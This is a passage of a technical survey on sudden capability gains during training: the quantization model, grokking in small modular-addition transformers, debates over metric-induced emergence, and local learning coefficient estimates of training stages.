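Induction heads are unusual in leaving a mark on the average loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of why most sudden gains would not. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful first. The share of tokens that need the $k$th skill follows a power law, $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens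 from $b$ to $a$, the average loss after $n$ skills is

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k,\qquad L_n-a\;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}\ \text{approximately}$$

The second expression is a smooth power law of the kind that researchers find when they plot loss against model size or data.

In the invented example below, $\alpha=1$, and each skill lowers the loss on its own tokens from 6 to 1. The time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful, so the model learns the first skill at step 100 and the $n$th at step $100n^2$.

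| Skills learned | Training step | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the latest skill | Fall on the tokens that need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 5 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 0.030 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.03 | 0.0003 | 5 |

The model learns every skill in a single step, and the loss on the tokens that use it always falls by the same amount. But the tenth skill barely changes the average loss, and the hundredth would be indistinguishable from the noise between batches. On this account, the formation of induction heads is visible because repeated text is very common. Skill use is probably less uneven in real language than in the example. Michaud and colleagues estimate an $\alpha$ of about 0.083 from the Pythia models, and by the formula even the most useful skill would help with only about 8% of tokens.

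The researchers tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. For each subtask, a small network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the explanation can work when the data consist of separate skills, as they did here by design.

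Abrupt changes are less clear in natural text. Across Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Predicting those tokens may require many skills, or learning may simply be gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. With only one run per size, an apparent drop could also be noise. Noise is less of a concern for changes during training, since Chang and colleagues found that sudden changes in a token's surprisal recurred across five runs.

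### Grouping examples by how their loss falls

Average loss can hide sudden gains. One way to find them is to group examples whose losses fall at the same time, but an example that needs two skills has two drops in its loss curve and fits neither skill's group. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore also splits each example's loss by the direction in which the weights are moving, using a method called projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA).

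A model with 9 million parameters corresponds to a point in a space of 9 million dimensions, and each training step moves the point. POLCA first chooses a few directions in this space. At regular checkpoints, it takes the directions in which the loss curves most sharply (the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), leaving out whatever overlaps with directions it already has. Training only oscillates along some of these directions, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

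The next calculation finds how much of the change in an example's loss comes from movement along each direction. For example $x$, direction $b$ and weights $\theta_t$, it is approximately

$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t)\approx\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

with a further term for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance moved. If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.03, this direction lowers the example's loss by 0.06. Adding up these amounts over the run gives one curve for each example in each direction. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar curves, treating each direction separately.

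Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, whose curves clearly differ, but could not pick out the additions that involve carrying a one. In the best cluster, 51% of the examples had a carry, about what chance would give. The figure was 97% for POLCA and 79% for an older method that allocates loss changes to individual weights instead of chosen directions.

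In 35.5% of POLCA's clusters, the breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. Clusters based on ordinary loss curves had no breakthroughs that late. The 35.5% figure may be too high, because the researchers place each breakthrough where the curve bends most, however slight the bend.

They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, and in 22 of them a simple grammatical pattern described at least one cluster. One cluster, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clusters of ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. The team settled the final labels by hand after reading the examples nearest the centre of each cluster, so the clusters may look neater than they are.

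Using POLCA on large models takes a lot of compute because it needs curvature calculations and very frequent measurements. In the addition experiment, the team measured the loss every 20 steps, far more often than Pythia's public checkpoints would allow.

### Dividing a run into states

A less demanding detector uses only summary measurements of the weights. Hu and colleagues recorded 14 of them at each checkpoint, including the average size of the weights and the spread of each weight matrix's singular values. They rescaled every measurement to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then fitted a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical model which assumes that the run is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state $k$ produces measurements scattered around its own average $\mu_k$, and the chance of entering a state depends only on the state before:

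$$p(s_t\mid s_{t-1}),\qquad \tilde z_t\mid s_t=k\;\sim\;\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at checkpoint $t$, $\tilde z_t$ is the list of rescaled measurements, and $\Sigma_k$ describes their scatter. The number of states is chosen to give a good fit, with a penalty for extra states. The result is a "training map" of the states and the routes that runs take between them.

One map covers 40 runs, with different seeds, of a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. All runs began in the same state and reached a low loss in another. Some moved there directly, while others passed through one or two more states and took thousands of epochs longer. On the direct route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. On the slower routes, it first fell by either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations, so both smaller and larger drops were associated with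 delay. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning.

The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in how long these runs took to learn the task. These shares are calculated from the whole run, so they describe it only after the fact, and a slow run is bound to spend more of its time in the states that precede success.

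A hidden Markov model divides every training run into states, even when the run changes gradually. Forty runs of the image classifier ResNet18 all passed through the same sequence of states while their weights only grew and spread out. A boundary between states is therefore a reason to examine that part of the run, but other measurements are needed to establish whether anything changed abruptly.

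The maps are more informative about what makes training erratic. Removing two stabilising components from ResNet18 made the map fork into two branches. Runs on one branch needed about 3,500 steps to reach the target accuracy, and runs on the other needed about 7,300. For the addition task, putting back a normalisation layer and using smaller batches removed the fork and made learning about 30 times faster. The same task can have long delays or almost none, depending on the training setup.

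*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same 14 measurements to language models that receive their training text in different orders. It finds five states and keeps them fixed to compare how much of the run is spent in each state under each order. This comparison does not depend much on whether the boundaries between states are sharp.

### Jumps created by the metric

The sudden gains that all these detectors find could result from the way researchers score the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to reports that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. The same argument applies to a single model during training.

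Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For a ten-token answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

| Probability that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
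| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one each time, while exact-match accuracy hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test increases the contrast, because a model with 0.1% accuracy will usually get none of 100 questions right and appear to lack the ability.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to acquire multiplication and addition suddenly as model size increased, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that progress was smooth when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer instead of requiring a perfect one. When they used more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had marked as emergent appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and one that gives a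 full point if the correct option is the model's most probable and nothing otherwise.

A smooth metric can also mislead if it does not measure the skill. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, the same edit count barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to whether the answers were right. A model can get closer to the correct string of letters without getting better at solving the puzzle. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that changing the metric does not remove the jumps in some other tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

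Jumps in measures that have no threshold answer the objection better. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score is the difference between the losses at two token positions, and choosing other positions led to the same conclusion. In the controlled experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer's loss suddenly fell almost to zero as its induction circuit formed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in word length, vocabulary and other continuous measures of a model's language. These changes are weaker evidence than independent measurements would be, because one change in the model's output could shift them all.

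*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. This loss is low only if the model predicts every token well, just as exact match requires every token to be correct. Addition models trained with different seeds still fell into two groups, one with low error and one with high error. This result compares separate runs, so it does not show how quickly any one model moved from high error to low.

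Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of much larger models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On two sets of exam questions, MMLU (English) and C-Eval (Chinese), all three models scored at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was the same when the team measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

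They also used the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, with which Schaeffer and colleagues had found that sudden gains disappear. The score improved before the threshold but never fell below 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 25%. The models therefore improved early on by becoming less confident in wrong answers, but they still could not tell which answer was right.

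In the curves of Du and colleagues, however, performance starts to improve at a definite point and then climbs gradually. Their checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, which would not reveal a transition as brief as the formation of induction heads. The loss threshold of 2.2 also does not apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

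## Grokking: late generalisation in small networks

Sudden gains in a large model are hard to explain because nobody knows everything the model computes. Researchers have a much fuller account of one small network that learns a form of addition and shows grokking, the jump to correct answers long after memorisation. They can follow its mechanism from the first traces to its final form.

### The original finding

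In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of arithmetic operations. They trained each network on some of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest. An arbitrary symbol stood for each number, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations.

Their clearest case was division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network trained on half of the possible equations and got nearly all of them right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half it did hardly better than chance until step 100,000, and needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The loss on these held-out equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which would normally be a reason to stop training.

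The delay depended on the amount of data. In a task on permutations of five objects, the network needed about a quarter of the table to generalise, and near that limit, removing another 1% of the equations increased the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose more or less together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. On the operation $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

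### Taking apart a network that adds

Modular addition is well suited to a complete analysis. With a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test the network on all of them. A one-layer transformer can learn the task. The answers also repeat, since adding 113 to either number does not change the answer. Fourier analysis, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves, is a standard mathematical tool for such patterns.

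In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these advantages to work out how such a network calculates $a+b$ modulo 113. The network takes $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input and outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer $c$. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Their transformer had four attention heads and a feedforward layer of 512 neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, with strong weight decay. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

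The network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by adding angles. A frequency $k$ sets the angle for each unit, $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and the calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together and combine the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

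$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$ by calculating $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. With $s$ short for $a+b$, this equals

$$\cos(w_kc)\cos(w_ks)+\sin(w_kc)\sin(w_ks)$$

4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

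The third step needs no further multiplication of variables, because $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$ are constants that the output weights can store. Its result reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder.

The same method works for $5+4$ modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, a full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The readout then gives these scores:

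| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but adding a second widens its lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives the correct answer almost no lead. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

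Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network's output. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output slightly hurt performance. Four more networks trained from other random seeds used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies.

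### Watching the circuit form

Once they knew the key frequencies, the team could measure how far the circuit had developed at earlier points in the run. They wrote the network's logits as a sum of waves and defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies and a constant. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorisation, and rises as its answers come to depend on the circuit.

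| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary training and test curves stay almost flat for 8,000 epochs while the circuit grows. Test accuracy stays low because what the network has memorised still adds noise to its answers on new pairs. The test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes most of this noise and the total size of the weights falls sharply.

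These measures reconstruct a run's history after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. The team found that taking the highest excluded loss over all 56 possible frequencies gives similar curves, so someone could follow a run during training, but they would need to know beforehand that the network was going to add angles. The measures also give no threshold for predicting when test accuracy will jump.

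### Why the general solution replaces the memorised one

It is not obvious why a network should change at all once it gets every training example right. The reason is that the loss can still fall, because a larger logit for the correct answer makes the network more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, however, and weight decay in effect adds a penalty for these:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{prediction}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

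Here $\|\theta\|$ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. On their account, grokking happens when a network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first. Training then reduces the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. In their simple simulation, two lookup tables stood in for the circuits. Test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables were equally quick to learn.

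The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, whereas a single rule for addition covers them all. Suppose a generalising circuit always needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain logit, while a memorising circuit needs 20 for 1,000 examples and 40 for 4,000. The memorising circuit is then more efficient with 1,000 examples and the generalising circuit with 4,000, so they are equally efficient at some critical dataset size in between.

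To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the addition circuit. As the dataset grew, the norm needed to produce a given logit increased in the first group and stayed the same in the second, although it varied a good deal between seeds.

They also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they made no errors, then continued training on only a small part of it. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, even though the networks had seen nothing new. As the theory predicted, the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, and most of nine further tasks gave the same result. This is the best evidence for the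 theory, since most other explanations of grokking give no reason to expect a network to lose a rule that still fits all its data.

The evidence on semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy, is weaker. Semi-grokking could happen near the critical size if the network ends up with a mixture of both circuits, but the theory does not require it. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way, and one example reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully.

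The critical size is also less definite than the theory predicts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of roughly 70%, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The theory also doesn't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. A more serious problem is that Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Varma et al. suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar but weaker effect. That would fit the finding that grokking takes longer with less weight decay, but they did not test it.

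### Making the delay appear and disappear

The size of the weights controls the delay even in tasks that do not normally show one. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that networks generalise best when their weight norm is close to some value $w_c$. A network with larger weights can fit the training data in many ways that fail on new data. If it starts at a larger norm $w_0$, it quickly finds one of these, and the training loss then gives it almost no reason to move. Only weight decay, at a rate $\gamma$, still shrinks the weights. The norm after $t$ steps is about $w_0e^{-\gamma t}$, and it reaches $w_c$ when

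$$t\approx\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay before the network generalises. This relation held in modular addition over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay, although some seeds always took longer than others.

Liu and colleagues then produced grokking in an image classifier by giving it unusually large initial weights and training it on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000. A network that classified film reviews, with initial weights six times the normal size, fitted its training reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. With normal initial weights, it generalised early. Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated grokking in the modular-addition transformer by starting with smaller weights and holding their norm constant. The long delay therefore results from how people train these networks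 and is not an unavoidable stage in learning addition. Hu and colleagues' faster runs with normalisation and smaller batches support this conclusion.

Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggest it may occur wherever a search for solutions balances error against complexity. Circuit efficiency would then be one version of a more general effect.

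### Looking for grokking in language models

The addition network saw the same 3,800 examples thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its training text about once. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition using five-digit addition, which has 10 billion possible questions. When every batch contained new questions, training and test loss fell together and the network did not grok, though the loss on individual digits of the answer still dropped abruptly. When they restricted the network to 700 examples, it memorised them first and generalised later. A network that learned to continue repeated sequences also grokked only when its examples were limited, though induction heads still formed abruptly on fresh data. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in a language model without an earlier period of memorisation.

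Repetition may become more common, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking matters for language models because high-quality human text is running out, and longer training on the same text might lead to better generalisation. It reports no experiment testing this, and training a large model for anything like the thousandfold delay in Power and colleagues' example would be far too expensive. Varma and colleagues expect language to involve many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. If so, a model would probably not switch from memorising to generalising all at once.

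Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such a switch in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the loss on 10,000 training passages in each of four domains, including mathematics and code, at ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They found no switch in the model as a whole. But when they paired groups of passages with groups of similar questions, they found what they call local grokking, where accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off.

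The measurements don't fully support the name. Li et al. acknowledge that the loss on a passage may settle before the model has trained on it, in which case the model cannot have memorised it. They also grouped passages whose loss settled at the same checkpoint, and questions whose answers became reliably correct at the same checkpoint, so every pair of groups is bound to show a plateau and a jump. The only evidence is the delay between the plateau and the jump, and that delay depends on how they matched passages with questions.

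Their internal measurements may be more useful. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, passages from the same domain took increasingly similar routes through the experts, while pairs from mathematics and code showed no such trend. The similarity of routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at .93 to .98, depending on the domain. But there were at most ten checkpoints, and with so few, any two quantities that change steadily during training could correlate this well. If the relation holds in other models, developers could monitor generalisation without running benchmarks.

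Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the changes, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out set to compare with the training data. They tried to supply one with a standard grammar test, in which a model should give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. In a pair like "the students laugh" and "the students laughs", the phrase that matters is "students laugh" or "students laughs". They divided the pairs by whether either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and measured the lag

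$$\Delta t=t_{\text{unseen}}(80\%)-t_{\text{seen}}(80\%)$$

where each $t$ is the first checkpoint at which accuracy on that group reached 80%.

They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, using three seeds for the 60-million-parameter model. Six grammatical patterns were neither too easy nor too hard to show a lag. In five of them, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% on seen phrases before unseen ones, and in at least two of the three seeds the lag was longer than random divisions of the same pairs would usually produce. The sixth pattern showed no lag.

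This is a fairer comparison than the one for OLMoE, but it does not show that the models first memorised phrases and then learned rules. A phrase counted as seen even if it first occurred after the models had reached 80%. Phrases that occur in the training text also tend to use common words, and Chang and colleagues found that frequency largely determines when a model learns a token. So the models may have learned the grammar of common words first. Comparing seen and unseen phrases made of equally common words would help settle the question.

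## Measuring the loss landscape during training

The progress measures for grokking came from a network whose algorithm researchers had already worked out. A measurement that doesn't require knowing the algorithm would be more useful for language models. One candidate uses the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the weights, to estimate how many weight settings near a checkpoint give almost the same loss.

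### Many weights, one function

A network with two weights that computes $y=w_1w_2x$ can learn to double its input with the weights 1 and 2, 4 and 0.5, or any other pair on the curve $w_1w_2=2$. Larger networks have far more freedom of this kind. For example, if later layers ignore a neuron's output, the weights that feed into that neuron can take any value.

Statisticians call such models singular. Classical statistics assumes a bowl-shaped landscape with a single best parameter setting at the bottom, and measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the parameter count with a number that depends on the shape of the landscape. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this number to individual trained networks.

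Suppose the loss has a local minimum at $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. As the tolerance shrinks, this volume follows

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ have less influence, and the logarithm disappears when $m=1$.

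With a single weight, the volume is the length of an interval. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$.

| Tolerance | Interval for $w^2$ | Interval for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
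| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter shrinks the interval for $w^2$ tenfold, but the interval for $w^4$ only about threefold. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to $\lambda$. The steepness of the bowl does not change $\lambda$ either. The intervals for $100w^2$ are ten times shorter than those for $w^2$, but $\lambda$ is 1/2 for both.

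In a model with $d$ parameters where the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the coefficient is $d/2$. The network that doubles its input has two weights but a coefficient of 1/2, because its loss stays constant along the curve $w_1w_2=2$. Lau and colleagues describe the coefficient informally as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

A solution with a low coefficient is simple for a particular model to implement, but it may be complex in other ways. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight and computes $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is lower for the table (1/16) than for the simple function (1/2). They consider the example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of simplicity are closer in real networks, but nobody has proved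 it.

### Why the theory predicts stages

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all weight settings according to how well they fit the data. After $n$ examples, the region around a minimum $w^*$ has a free energy of roughly

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. Most of the probability lies in the region with the lowest free energy. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so more data can make a more complex solution worthwhile.

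For example, suppose one region has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 40 but a loss 0.01 lower. The more complex region becomes more probable once $0.01n$ exceeds $30\log n$, which happens at about 31,000 examples. Around that point the probability shifts quickly to it, which is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense.

Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights and does not compare regions in this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that small autoencoders jumped between solutions under both kinds of learning, and that the estimated coefficient jumped at the same time. These results are encouraging, but they come from toy models.

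### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near a checkpoint and see how much worse the loss becomes:

1. Start at the checkpoint $w^*$ and compute its loss on $n$ training examples.
2. Take many small steps. Each one follows the gradient on a batch of examples, adds random noise, and includes a pull back towards the checkpoint:

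$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{s}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\right]+\text{noise},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}$$

3. Discard the early steps, until the loss stops rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the checkpoint's own loss, and rescale:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\overline{L}-L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $s$ is both the step size and the variance of the noise, $L_B$ is the loss on the batch, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. The one-weight examples show why the rescaling works. If the pull is negligible, the average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for a loss of $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

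Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step. With 1,000 samples per checkpoint, measuring 100 checkpoints would take about as much compute as 100,000 training steps. This is manageable for a small model but a serious burden for a large one.

The estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings, above all the step size. If the step size is too small, the sampler does not explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation breaks down. The estimate can be negative when the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint prevents this, but too strong a pull outweighs the effect of the loss.

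The pull also makes the estimate depend on steepness, which the coefficient itself ignores. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the formula for a direction in which the loss rises as $\frac{1}{2}\mu w^2$. Its contribution is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

When $n\beta\mu$ equals $\gamma$, the direction counts as 1/4 and looks the same as a direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$.

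Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and have a coefficient that mathematicians can calculate exactly. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Researchers don't have exact values for transformers or ordinary image classifiers, so they compare estimates from similar models and don't rely much on any single estimate. In the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Training loss could not have distinguished most of these runs, because it had reached zero.

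### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feedforward layers. They smoothed its curve of estimates and divided its training into stages, with a boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat on a logarithmic time scale, including at its peaks. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage.

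| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | to predict from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | to use token positions and common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | to attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | to continue repeated patterns with induction heads |
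| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing that the team identified |

The in-context learning score, which compares the loss late in a passage with the loss early in it, improved in the fourth stage, as Olsson and colleagues' work would suggest. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to pass information to one another in the second stage, before the model's output or attention patterns showed any sign of induction.

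The other model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression. Each of its passages contained input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, which was different for every passage. The model had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicted zero, the best guess without using the earlier pairs |
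| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learned to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | got worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalisation layer fell to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same collapse spread to earlier normalisation layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing that the team identified |

The regression model is stronger evidence for the method. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 its loss fell by only 0.12, so an engineer watching the loss would have seen almost no change. During that time the coefficient fell by 56 and the model became less reliable on unusual inputs. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the coefficient fell partly because weights collapsed, so the model's output no longer depended on many of its parameters. Simpler statistics based on the curvature of the loss did not show clear boundaries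 in this model.

In the language model, the stages match the changes less closely. Attention to the previous token began to increase in some heads during the second stage and was still increasing in the fourth. The team also chose what to look for after dividing the run into stages, and with enough measurements, at least one will show a change in almost any stretch of early training. Runs with other seeds gave similar divisions, so the boundaries are unlikely to be noise in the estimates.

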